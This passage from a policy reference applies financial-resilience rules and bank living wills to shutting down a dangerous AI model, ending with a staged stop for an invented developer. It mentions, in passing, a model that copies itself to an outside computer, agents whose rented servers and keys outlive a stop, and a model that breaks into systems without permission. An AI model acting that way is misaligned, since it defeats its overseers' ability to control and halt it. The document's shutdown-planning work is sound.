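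The registers have gaps. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024), firms have to supply details of subcontractors only when a service supports a critical or important function, which keeps the paperwork proportionate. But staff may start using a model to draft emails and gradually come to rely on it for approving payments, and its supply chain stays out of the register until someone reclassifies the service. Firms also submit their registers only once a year, so a software company could change models in February and the authorities might not learn of it until the following spring.

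The data were poor at first. In a 2024 trial that the European Supervisory Authorities ran with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 per cent of the registers passed every quality check, although many of the others had just a few errors. Designation also depends on the firms' own judgements. According to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*, one screening test is whether at least a tenth of a supplier's customers in a given category would find it highly difficult to move. Each customer makes that assessment itself, and a firm that wants to look well prepared has a reason to call its supplier easy to replace.

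The UK has no equivalent register yet. A new regime for reporting incidents and third-party suppliers begins on 18 March 2027, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect it to help regulators identify more suppliers for designation. In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published guidance on the use of AI. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (Mondaq, 2026) advises firms to map both their own use of AI and their exposure through suppliers that rely on it.

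Customers' registers would be more reliable if an authority could check them against developers' reports. A hospital may not know which model its records software uses, but the software company does, and so does the developer that bills it. The authority could compare the two lists and investigate any differences.

### How few developers, and how many customers

Because the DORA registers are confidential, the best public evidence comes from surveys. The Bank of England and the FCA released their fourth survey of AI, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 firms that responded used AI, and that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that completed the full questionnaire. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the AI systems that firms reported and 53 per cent of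 those they rated as highly material to their business.

The three largest model suppliers accounted for 54 per cent of the model-supplier relationships that firms reported, and the three largest cloud companies for 79 per cent of those with cloud suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported 44 per cent for models and 73 per cent for cloud. The rise may be real, but the two surveys are not directly comparable because the regulators changed the mix of firms and the scope of the questions. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and both surveys describe only the firms that took part.

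A share of relationships is a rough guide to dependence, because a bank with a small trial contract and a bank whose whole call centre runs on the model each count as one relationship. The finding that ten respondents ran 62 per cent of the highly material systems may be more useful to a regulator, because checking those ten firms' plans would cover more than half of such systems in the sample.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 per cent of the financial firms in its worldwide survey used OpenAI's models, 57 per cent used Google's and 35 per cent used Anthropic's. The shares total well over 100 per cent, so many firms must use more than one developer, which is encouraging. But a bank that writes software with one model and answers customers with another depends on both and may have no backup for either. The benchmarking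 company Evident, which follows the 50 largest banks, found that OpenAI's technology was behind a third of their AI uses, down from half the year before, according to Computer Weekly's *Banks reduce reliance on OpenAI as strategies mature*. Evident's chief executive called this natural diversification.

It is uncertain whether firms are becoming better able to leave a supplier. Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England* reports that an expert panel at the Bank expects AI to spread faster than suppliers become replaceable, partly because computing power and skilled people are in short supply. In the October survey, many firms described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan.

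### Deciding how long is too long

The British rules on operational resilience start from the services that customers receive. A firm must identify its "important business services", whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the firm or the financial system. These services must have a user outside the firm, so cash withdrawals would normally count but staff payroll usually would not. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, which is the greatest disruption that would be bearable. It must also identify the people, technology and suppliers that the service needs, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. Firms had until March 2025 to meet that standard.

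A bank must plan for losing a model even if its supplier is reliable, but it does not need to guess why the model might disappear. The bank's stated tolerance for disruption also gives the regulator a definite standard for checking the fallback. If a bank says that customers can wait two days for a decision on a blocked payment, any fallback that takes a week to start is inadequate.

Each firm sets its tolerance for disruption by looking at its own services. Two days without one bank's payment checks may be bearable when its customers can use another bank. If forty banks lose the same model at the same time, their customers can't switch, and a tolerance that was sensible for each bank alone may be too long. An AI regime would need the authority to set a second, shorter tolerance for some services, assuming that every firm offering the service has lost its model.

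### Exit plans, stressed exits and switching rights

DORA's Article 28 requires a firm to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming the service to its clients. It has to identify alternatives and write a transition plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. The plan must allow for the supplier failing or its service deteriorating. The firm must review the plan periodically and test it "sufficiently", a term the law does not define. RegTech Analyst, passing on advice from the compliance company Copla, tells firms to test their plans for all 19 designated suppliers at least once a year.

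The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, distinguishes two kinds of exit in its statement on outsourcing: a planned exit, in which a bank leaves a supplier for commercial reasons and can take its time, and a stressed exit, in which it leaves because the supplier has failed or become insolvent. The PRA expects a plan for both whenever the outsourcing is material, but lets the bank choose how to leave as long as its important services continue. It also encourages temporary measures that would be unsuitable in the long run. For example, a bank might deposit a copy of a supplier's software with a third party so that it could keep using the software for a while after the supplier collapsed.

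The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers in every industry a right to switch suppliers. Since 12 September 2025, suppliers can require no more than two months' notice. The old supplier then normally has up to 30 days to help with the move, and must keep the service running during that time. If it can show that 30 days is not technically feasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for switching, although they may still pass on the cost of transferring data when a customer uses two clouds side by side.

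These rights would probably cover many AI models that developers offer as an online service, but they would not give customers everything they need to switch. A customer can take its own data but has no right to the model's weights, which are the developer's trade secret. A rival's model may give different answers to the same instructions, so the customer has to test everything again. A switch that takes two months' notice and 30 days of moving is also far too slow for a service that can bear only one day of disruption. The Data Act mainly helps by making it cheaper to have a second supplier ready before a disruption.

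All three sets of rules also rely to some extent on the old supplier's service continuing for a while. DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps serving the customer. The Data Act has a similar requirement, and the PRA's deposited software lets a bank keep operating without the supplier. If an authority halted a model because it was dangerous, none of this would be available, and a deposited copy of the weights would itself be a hazard. When Anthropic disabled two of its models in June 2026 after a US export order, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). An exit plan for a frontier model therefore has to work immediately and without the developer's cooperation.

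### Shelby's AI Resilience Framework

In *The AI Resilience Gap* (July 2026), Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes a way to bring AI under existing resilience rules. Shelby argues that most AI governance focuses on whether a system is accurate, fair and well supervised. A model can meet all three standards and still be a single point of failure for a service. In many firms, the model-risk team assesses the AI while another team handles continuity, and the two rarely share a list of what the firm depends on.

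The framework has five steps. The firm first lists every AI component behind each important service, including those inside purchased software. It then classifies each component by criticality, meaning how badly its loss would affect the service, and by substitutability, which has three classes. A component is substitutable if the firm could switch to another model or supplier with acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could continue without it in a reduced form, for instance with staff or simpler software, within the impact tolerance. It is irreducible if the service would stop without it. The firm uses these classifications to sort components into four tiers.

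| Tier | Component | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan for exit, obtain assurance from the supplier, and redesign the service so that something can replace the component |
| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for working without it and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Contain it, and watch that it does not spread into critical services |
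| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The third step is to extend impact tolerances to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones. The fourth is to give every component above tier 4 a fallback. Shelby insists that a fallback counts only if the firm has paid for it. Human oversight, which firms often cite as their protection, works only if the firm employs enough people who can still do the job without AI and who practise often. The final step is to add up all the uses of a single supplier, because several minor uses can amount to a major dependence.

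One of Shelby's invented cases shows how a chatbot can change tier without the firm noticing. The firm uses the chatbot to answer customers but still has a contact centre big enough to take over, so the chatbot is in tier 2. The chatbot works well, and the firm cuts the contact centre to save money. Once the remaining staff can no longer take over, the chatbot belongs in tier 1, although nobody has changed the software or decided to accept the risk.

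The framework is a proposal, and Shelby tries it only on stylised examples. It also gives each component a single class, which is a drawback when preparing for a deliberate stop. A chatbot with a rival model on standby is substitutable if the developer of its main model has an outage. But if an authority halts every model with a certain dangerous ability, the rival model may be unavailable too, and the firm would have to rely on its contact centre. Firms could class each component twice, first assuming that only its current model is unavailable and then assuming that all similar models are too.

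### A service that works and gives worse answers

Most resilience rules were written for outages, which are easy to notice. A model can also stay available while its answers get worse, perhaps because the customers have changed or the developer has altered the model. Shelby describes a lender whose model still scores every application on time after the lender enters a new market, but scores the new applicants inaccurately. The usual monitoring would not detect the problem.

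A safety measure could have the same effect. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model might partially stop the service by blocking certain requests or sending some customers to a weaker model. The service would stay up, but a hospital's security team may find that the model now refuses to examine suspicious code, and a program that uses the model automatically may mishandle the refusals without anyone noticing. Customers need to be able to detect these problems, and the authority needs to know about them to estimate accurately how much harm a partial stop does.

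Shelby's remedy is to test the model regularly with questions whose answers the firm already knows, and to switch to the fallback when too many answers are wrong. The test needs enough questions to distinguish a failing model from a working one. Suppose a model normally gets 96 per cent right, and the firm would regard 90 per cent as a failure. With 200 questions a day, the firm would expect 8 errors from the working model and 20 from the failing one. If it raises the alarm at 14 errors, it has about a 94 per cent chance of catching the failure on the first day, and would get a false alarm about once a month. With only 20 questions a day, it would expect about one error from the working model and two from the failing one, which is too small a difference to be reliable.

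This is harder when the model belongs to someone else. Shelby acknowledges that the developer may change the model without notice and that the customer cannot inspect its inner workings. In the British survey, 77 per cent of firms relied on deep technical understanding to oversee the AI systems they had built, but only 24 per cent did so for systems from outside suppliers. Requiring developers to announce every material change would help, because customers could run a larger test on the day each change took effect.

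### Choosing a fallback

How much a fallback costs depends on the task, and there is little public evidence on the amounts. The table instead shows which kinds of stop each fallback would survive, which is easier to judge. A "shared fault" is a danger found in many leading models at once, which leads an authority to halt all of them.

| Fallback | The developer withdraws its newest model | The developer closes altogether | Leading models have a shared fault |
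|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same developer | Works if the older model lacks the fault | Fails | Works if the older model lacks the fault |
| Rival's model | Works | Works if the rival has room | Fails |
| Open-weight model run locally | Works | Works | Works if it lacks the fault |
| Conventional software | Works | Works | Works |
| Trained staff | Works | Works | Works |

An older model from the same developer is usually the cheapest fallback for customers, who already have a contract and a working connection. The developer bears most of the expense because it has to keep running a model that few people want. Developers would often prefer to retire old models and use the computers for new ones, so a regulator might have to require them to keep old models available alongside new ones for a time. An older model is also less likely to have a dangerous new ability. The June 2026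 order covered only Anthropic's two most advanced models, so customers who were ready to use an older one had an obvious fallback.

A customer that keeps a rival's model as a backup has to pay for a second set of tests and repeat them whenever the rival releases a new version. It also needs software that can send a request to either model, which Shelby recommends building from the start. Sending a small part of the daily work to the rival is a good way to check that the backup still works. The backup protects the customer if its main developer closes, as long as the rival can take on the extra work.

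The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on the customer's own computers. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, mentions open-source models and multiple suppliers as ways for banks to reduce their dependence, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*. The main cost is hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored compactly, at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes and require at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A smaller model needs far less memory and may be good enough for summarising letters. A customer that rents the chips from a cloud company depends on that company instead of the AI provider.

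Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models a more capable protection than people assume, but also more politically exposed, since most of the leading ones are Chinese and a government might restrict their use. Open-weight models could also make it harder for an authority to stop a dangerous capability. If it halted an American model because of its hacking ability, some customers might move to a weaker open-weight model with the same kind of ability, which nobody could recall. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attack.

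Conventional software follows rules that people have written, so it does not depend on any AI developer. It suits tasks such as checking payments against known patterns of fraud, but it cannot replace a model that reads and answers free text. There is also a risk that a firm will dismantle this software once it adopts a model. Shelby gives the example of a bank that replaces its old rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then retires the rules. To keep them usable, the bank would have to pay someone to update them as fraud changes, and occasionally run them alongside the model to compare the results.

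Trained staff can take over the widest range of tasks and would still be available in any halt to AI, but they are slow, and they lose their skills if they never use them. Suppose a model doubles what each employee can do in a day. If staff work without it one day in every twenty to stay in practice, the firm loses half a day's output each time, or 2.5 per cent of the total. The firm would still need about twice as many people to do all the work without the model, so staff would usually have to do urgent work first and let the rest wait.

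### A 24-hour tolerance and a ten-day check

Suppose a health insurer uses a frontier model to decide whether to pay for treatment. The model handles 6,000 requests a day, 600 of them urgent. The insurer's impact tolerance is 24 hours, and its exit plan is to move to a rival's model. But it needs ten working days to validate any new model, because a wrong refusal could harm a patient.

An authority halts the first model at 9 a.m. on a Monday, and the tolerance runs out at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If validation starts at once, it finishes on the Friday of the following week. The new model takes over the next Monday, two weeks after the halt and 13 days after the tolerance ran out. The exit plan may be a workable way to change supplier, but it does not cover those two weeks.

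The insurer could validate the rival's model in advance and have it ready. If the rival replaces its model three times a year and immediately withdraws the old version, the insurer must repeat the ten-day check each time. That leaves the insurer without an approved standby for 30 of roughly 250 working days a year, or 12 per cent of the time. It could close the gap if the rival agreed to run each old version for another two weeks.

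Alternatively, the insurer can cover the two weeks with people. A nurse who knows the rules can decide 40 requests a day, so 15 nurses could decide all 600 urgent cases. If the insurer retains 30 nurses, they can decide 1,200 cases a day, leaving 4,800 routine requests undecided each day. After ten working days the backlog is 48,000. If the new model can then handle 9,000 requests a day and the nurses keep working, the insurer clears 4,200 of the backlog daily and needs more than two further weeks to catch up.

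On these figures, the insurer would decide urgent requests within 24 hours but take far longer over routine ones. It might reasonably set a tolerance of 24 hours for urgent requests and six weeks for routine ones. A supervisor could check whether the insurer still employs at least 15 nurses who can do this work. With only five, it would decide 200 urgent requests a day and leave 400 patients waiting, regardless of its plan.

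### When everyone leaves at once

So far the rival has had room for another customer. Suppose instead that a developer serving 40 per cent of all demand has to stop, and all of its customers turn to the other developers. Those developers were serving 60 per cent of demand and must now serve 100, which is 67 per cent more than before. In general, if the developer that stops has a share s of the demand, the others have to increase their output by

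s / (1 − s).

The increase is 25 per cent for a developer with 20 per cent of the market and 150 per cent for one with 60 per cent.

Whether the other providers can absorb the displaced demand depends on how much spare computing capacity they have. If they normally use 75 per cent of their capacity to serve 60 units of demand, they can serve at most 80. They could therefore take on only 20 of the 40 displaced units, leaving 20 unserved. To absorb all 40, they would have to normally use no more than 60 per cent of their capacity. Few companies would choose to leave two-fifths of their expensive equipment idle in case a competitor had to close.

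A customer can't tell from its own exit plan whether rival providers have room for everyone who might move at once. A bank that accounts for a small share of demand can test a move to a rival on a quiet Sunday and find that everything works. Four hundred customers of that size can each pass the same test even if there is space for only 200 of them. They may also be counting on the same consultants to carry out the move. Only an authority with everyone's plans can add them up, which is a good reason for a register to record each firm's chosen fallback as well as its current supplier.

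If the total exceeds the spare capacity, the authority can decide in advance which customers get it first. Suppose that 6 of the 40 units support hospitals, payments and other critical functions. These would fit within the 20 spare units, so only less urgent uses would go short. Without an agreed order, the capacity would go to whoever had reserved it or could pay the most, and a games company might get it before a hospital. Reservations help only if developers do not sell the same spare capacity to several customers.

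Other developers may also be able to find more capacity. They use many of their chips to train new models and could pause that work to serve customers, although chips set up for training may take time to convert. The halted developer also has many idle computers. If the danger is in its model and the computers are sound, rivals could rent them to run their own models. That would take contracts and technical preparation, and the authority would have to be sure that the halted model was no longer running on any of them.

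Extra computers would not help if the substitute models had the same fault as the halted one. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that an authority will have to halt a given model. If the causes of halts are unrelated, a customer with two models has a one in 10,000 chance of losing both in the same year. If 30 per cent of halts result from a fault that both models share, that chance rises to about 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times as high.

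Two apparently separate models might fail together because they were trained on similar data, run in the same cloud company's data centres or are covered by the same export order. An exit plan should therefore record not only the second supplier's name but also who built the underlying model, where it runs and which government could order it to stop. If these details are the same as for the first supplier, a hospital or bank needs other software or staff for the work that cannot wait.

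## Writing the shutdown plan

A customer's fallback, whether a rival's model or a team of nurses, takes time to start. The developer can give customers some of that time by stopping in stages, but only if its staff have decided beforehand what to stop first, who will stop it and which customers can wait. Large banks have to answer similar questions about their own failure, which in the United States they do in a living will.

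### What a living will contains

Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to submit a plan showing how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy quickly without endangering the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans together. *Informational content of a full resolution plan*, in the government's online edition of US regulations (eCFR), lists what a full plan must include.

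The bank has to identify its critical operations, which would threaten the country's financial stability if they stopped, and its core business lines. The regulations in the eCFR define a core business line as one whose failure would make the bank lose a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value. A payments service that earns little may be critical, while a very profitable credit-card business may not be, because other banks could easily replace it.

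It then maps these activities to the legal entities that carry them out. A large bank is a group of companies, and one activity may depend on several of them. Suppose a company in New York owns the bank's payments business, a sister company in Dublin employs the staff who run it, and the parent holds the software licence. If the parent goes bankrupt and loses the licence, payments may stop even though the New York company has plenty of money. The plan must therefore list the staff, buildings and systems that the companies share, the service agreements between them, and the owner or licensor of each important program.

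The bank must also estimate how much cash (liquidity) each important company would need in normal times and during a failure, and show where that cash would come from. It must state how long each step would take and what might prevent it, and name the senior official responsible for the plan.

The international standard is the Financial Stability Board's Key Attributes, a set of twelve principles for handling failing financial firms. According to the FSB's *The importance of resolution planning and loss-absorbing capacity*, the Board adopted them in October 2011 and the G20 leaders endorsed them a month later. Under the eleventh, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Recovery and resolution planning* (2024), each country should keep plans for any domestic firm that could be systemically important if it failed. A recovery plan sets out how the firm would try to save itself, and a resolution plan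 sets out what would happen if it could not. Both plans should be informed by the authority's assessment of whether the firm could fail in an orderly way.

Three large regional American banks that were not on the global list failed in 2023. The FSB concluded that authorities also need enough information to handle the failure of a bank that nobody had designated beforehand. An AI authority would need similar information about a small developer whose model suddenly proved dangerous, perhaps a two-page list of where the model runs and whom to call.

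### Points of entry and bridge banks

A bank's plan depends heavily on where in the group the failure procedure begins. With a single point of entry, only the parent company goes into bankruptcy or resolution. Its shareholders and bondholders take the losses, and the operating companies below it receive fresh capital and stay open. This suits a closely integrated group, but the parent has to send money to its subsidiaries before it files for bankruptcy. With multiple points of entry, several authorities deal separately with different parts of the group, as they would for HSBC or Santander, whose regional businesses are largely self-contained. This works only if each part can operate without the others.

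AI developers face a comparable choice. A developer that runs its model entirely on its own computers can shut down every service itself. If a cloud company also sells the model, and a defence ministry runs a copy in an isolated data centre, at least three organisations have to act to shut it down. The plan has to identify which copies the developer can stop by itself.

A bridge bank is a temporary bank that the FDIC controls. When a bank fails, the FDIC can transfer the deposits and the useful parts of the business to the bridge bank, leaving the shareholders' stake and most bondholders' claims with the failed bank. Customers keep their accounts and cards while the FDIC looks for a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, its bridge bank opened the following Monday, and First Citizens Bank took over most of the business two weeks later.

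A bridge company could do the same for a bankrupt AI developer whose model was sound. It would need the developer's engineers and its contracts for chips and electricity, so those contracts would have to remain valid after bankruptcy. If the model were dangerous, the bridge company could guard the weights and take over only the safe parts of the business, such as older models and the connections to customers.

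### How American regulators judged the plans

The agencies classify the faults they find as deficiencies or shortcomings. A deficiency is a weakness that both agencies agree could make the plan unworkable, and a bank that does not correct it faces stricter rules. A shortcoming is a less serious weakness that still raises doubts about the plan, or one that only one agency considers a deficiency.

In April 2016 the agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks. The Federal Reserve's *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* gives the reasons. Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and State Street could not reliably estimate how much cash their subsidiaries would need. Bank of New York Mellon, State Street and Wells Fargo had not made enough progress identifying shared services. The agencies told State Street and Wells Fargo that "stating all critical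 services are provided in the bank chain does not suffice". They also objected to Bank of New York Mellon's assumptions about using a bridge bank, and found errors in Wells Fargo's plan serious enough to undermine confidence in its preparations.

Bank of America's and JPMorgan's plans both relied on the parent company filing for bankruptcy before the money ran out, but neither plan had clear enough triggers for filing. The agencies told JPMorgan to link each trigger to a specific action and to forecasts of the cash and capital it would need. Without such triggers, directors could keep waiting for better news until the plan no longer worked.

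The agencies disagreed on two banks. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank received a joint rejection. The agencies found shortcomings in Citigroup's plan but no deficiencies. By December, four of the five rejected banks had corrected their deficiencies, and the agencies restricted some of Wells Fargo's activities until it corrected its own, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016).

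In June 2024 the agencies found shortcomings in how the 2023 plans of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan dealt with derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a share price. A bank may hold millions of them, and unwinding them in a crisis can use up a lot of cash. Citigroup's shortcoming was mainly the quality of its data. The other three banks had not shown that they could redo their calculations for conditions different from those in their plans. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports that all four banks had fixed their shortcomings, and that the agencies found no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans of the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones.

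The clean results in 2026 may mean that the plans have improved, but none of the eight banks has failed since, so nobody knows whether the plans would work. Jonathan Gould, who heads another bank regulator and sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026). The same day, FDIC chairman Travis Hill announced in *Statement by Chairman Travis Hill on Title I Feedback Letters* that he expects to reconsider parts of the living-will process with the Federal Reserve.

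Hill has already begun changing a separate FDIC rule, which covers insured banks and does not directly affect their parents' living wills. In April 2025 the FDIC waived some of that rule's requirements so that banks' plans would focus on what the agency needs to sell a failed bank over a weekend or run it briefly while looking for a buyer (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026). In June 2026 it proposed a much larger change. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026), banks would no longer have to write a failure scenario or a strategy for dealing with it, and the FDIC would no longer judge whether the plan was credible. Banks would instead supply operational facts, including a map of their computer systems, the daily cut-off times for processing deposits and loans, and the names of key staff who also work for a sister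 company.

Hill argues that the FDIC and the buyers will decide how to sell a failed bank, whatever the bank wrote years before. This is a good reason to collect facts, and a long essay about an imagined crisis would be of little use to someone trying to stop an AI model at night. However, the agencies found the missing triggers and the weak cash estimates in 2016 because the banks had to explain step by step how their failure would unfold. A developer should therefore supply both an up-to-date inventory and a short sequence of actions.

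The proposal would also bring the United States closer to the EU, where the authority writes the resolution plan using information from the bank. An AI authority should write at least part of the shutdown plan, because a developer has a commercial reason to look after its largest customers first. The authority could prioritize customers in the same order as when rivals' spare capacity runs short.

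### The British rule for ending a supplier's service

British regulators have the closest equivalent for cloud companies. Under their rules, a critical third party must prepare for the termination of any service that matters to the financial system, whatever the cause. It must have arrangements to end the service in an orderly and timely way and, where relevant, transfer it to someone else. It must also ensure that financial firms can recover their data and other assets, in an easily usable form where possible.

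In practice, a cloud company has to know which financial firms use each service, keep tools and staff available for exporting their data, and plan how it would help many of them leave at once. The rules also require the supplier to map the people, technology and subcontractors behind each important service, which it would need to do anyway to shut one down safely. They do not set a standard document or a number of days. The designations are so recent that there is little evidence of how well suppliers have prepared.

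The duty to return assets needs some changes for AI. A hospital can take back its records, its instructions to the model and its test questions. But many developers also let customers adjust a model with their own data, and the result is often a modified copy of the original weights. If the original model is dangerous, the developer cannot safely give the hospital its customised version. The developer should instead return the data used for the adjustments, so that the hospital can repeat them on another model.

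### Proposals for AI developers

Mehta's adaptation of banking rules includes "AI retirement and emergency shutdown plans" as the counterpart of the living will. Developers would commit in advance to procedures for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Preparing these procedures would also expose hidden dependencies before a crisis, much as the 2016 reviews exposed shared services that banks had not mapped. Mehta gives the idea one row in a table and does not specify what a plan should contain. Mehta also proposes that groups of outside experts keep ready-made responses to particular threats, such as disconnecting a model from a network or revoking its access to other systems.

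In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and assume that prevention will succeed. These policies have internal triggers for stronger safeguards but few arrangements for acting with other organisations after something has gone wrong. For example, they have no explicit response for a model that has copied itself to an outside computer but is not yet improving itself.

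Mengesha proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would choose scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a developer planning for an escaped model might assume that the cloud company will cut the network connection, while the cloud company plans to wait for the developer's instructions. The model would then stay connected, even though each plan looks sensible on its own.

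Mengesha supports the proposal with experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know how much money was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate. AI developers may likewise fail to cooperate when they are unsure how much risk is too much and what their rivals would do. The experiments are only indirect evidence about companies, and developers might not follow a plan they have filed. Mengesha expects developers to resist precise triggers because these limit their freedom, and suggests making them forfeit a bond if they fail to act when their own trigger is met. Publishing intentions without legal force might still improve coordination, but would probably be less effective when stopping would cost the developer a large part of its income.

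### What the plan must record

Neither proposal includes an inventory, but the contents of a living will suggest one. The entries below are an adaptation made for this reference.

| Subject | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy, including backups, unfinished versions and customised models, and who can start each one | A backup keeps running after the main service has closed |
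| Running agents | Each agent's task, owner, credentials and safe stopping point | An agent keeps its access to a customer's systems |
| Internal uses | Every team and automated process that relies on the model | Engineers lose a tool they need to carry out the stop |
| Cloud and government deployments | Who controls each one, and whom to call at any hour | A copy stays online because the developer cannot reach it |
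| Users whose safety depends on the service | What they use it for, their fallback and how long it takes to start | A hospital loses its prescription checks without warning |
| Staff | Who carries out each step, their deputies and the access they need | The only person with a key is on a plane |
| Restarting | What evidence would justify it, and who would check that evidence | Commercial pressure brings the model back before anyone has found the fault |

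An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. Its credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it into those systems. Stopping the model doesn't necessarily stop what the agent has already started. The agent may have rented a server, scheduled a program to run at midnight or created a new key, and all three would remain after the model stopped. The plan therefore has to cover both the agent and everything it can create.

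An agent can also do damage by stopping halfway through a task. If it is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system, an abrupt stop might leave some in the old system and the rest in the new one. Similarly, the FDIC wants to know a bank's cut-off times so that it knows when it can halt or redirect the movement of money. Each agent should regularly save its work at points where a person could take over, and the plan should record how far apart those points are.

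The difference between core business lines and critical operations matters when listing users. An advertising company might pay a developer $50 million a year but be able to manage without the developer's model, while a poison-information service pays $20,000 and cannot. The developer will know the advertising company well because it employs people to keep such customers happy. It may know nothing about the poison-information service, particularly if the service buys access through a reseller, so resellers should have to report such users.

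Under the FDIC's proposal, insured banks would file their information every three years and report material changes in between. An AI developer may copy weights to new servers every day, so it needs an inventory of copies that updates automatically. Someone must also check the inventory against download records and cloud bills, since a list that relied on people's memory would omit forgotten copies. The detailed inventory must stay confidential because a thief could use it to find every copy. Customers should receive a separate document with the order of the shutdown stages and the amount of warning to expect.

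Clear conditions for restarting can also make a stop less disruptive. If customers know the model will stay off until outside testers have confirmed a repair, they can decide whether to wait or move. An authority may also be more willing to order a stop that it knows how to reverse. The service should normally return in stages, starting with a small, closely observed group of users, and agents should receive new credentials.

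### A staged stop at Arden

Suppose that Arden, the invented developer whose model Bexley began to rent for its hospital software, has grown quickly. Its newest model, A2, runs on 10,000 servers for 20,000 business customers. Another 800 servers run A2 for 6,000 agents that work inside the company. An older and weaker model, A1, is still available, and a third model is in training. Testers discover that A2 sometimes breaks into computer systems without permission. They have looked for the same fault in A1 and not found it.

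Arden and the authority decide that the danger is serious but that they have two weeks for an orderly stop. All the figures are invented, and hours are counted from the decision.

| Stage | Time | Person responsible | Expected breakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze training and internal agents | Hours 0–1 | Head of computing | Up to 3 hours of training lost; about 120 agents stop halfway through a task that needs repair |
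| 2. Refuse new customers | Hours 1–2 | Head of sales | About 50 companies a day cannot sign up |
| 3. Move existing users to A1 | Hours 4–64 | Head of customer operations | About 1,000 customers find that their programs no longer work properly |
| 4. Keep only critical users on A2 | Hour 64 to day 14 | Head of service continuity | 970 of those customers must change their programs or use a fallback; 30 keep a restricted version of A2 |
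| 5. Switch A2 off | Day 14 | Head of security | Critical users whose fallback is not ready work by hand |

Arden freezes the training run first because doing so harms no customer. The internal agents are a more immediate danger, since A2 breaks into systems and these agents have access to Arden's own. But if some of them help keep the public service running, people must take over that work within the hour. Arden's engineers shouldn't use A2 to plan or carry out its own shutdown, even if they normally use it for everything else.

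Refusing new customers is easy and keeps the number of people who depend on A2 from growing, though it does not make A2 safer for existing customers. Arden must also tell its resellers to refuse new customers, who could otherwise join through them. It should not let a large customer double its use either.

The third stage depends on computing capacity. Suppose A1 needs 60 per cent as many servers as A2 for the same work. Moving all the customers will free 10,000 servers and occupy 6,000, but each group needs its A1 servers before it can give up its A2 ones. If Arden moves a tenth of the customers at a time, the first group needs 600 servers. Freezing the internal agents has just freed 800, so the move can start. Moving that group then frees 1,000 servers, more than enough for the next. If each group takes six hours, including checks, all ten take 60 hours. If Arden had left its internal agents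 running, it would have had to cut off some customers before it could move anyone.

By hour 64, about 1,000 customers have found that A1 cannot run their programs properly. Arden lets 30 of them return to A2 because lives or essential services depend on them. One is Bexley, whose hospitals are allowed to use A2 to check prescriptions and summarise records, but Arden has removed the tools A2 would need to reach other systems. Bexley kept the simple model it had used before and can restart and check it in ten days, which is within the two weeks. A hospital supplier that had thrown its old model away might have needed months.

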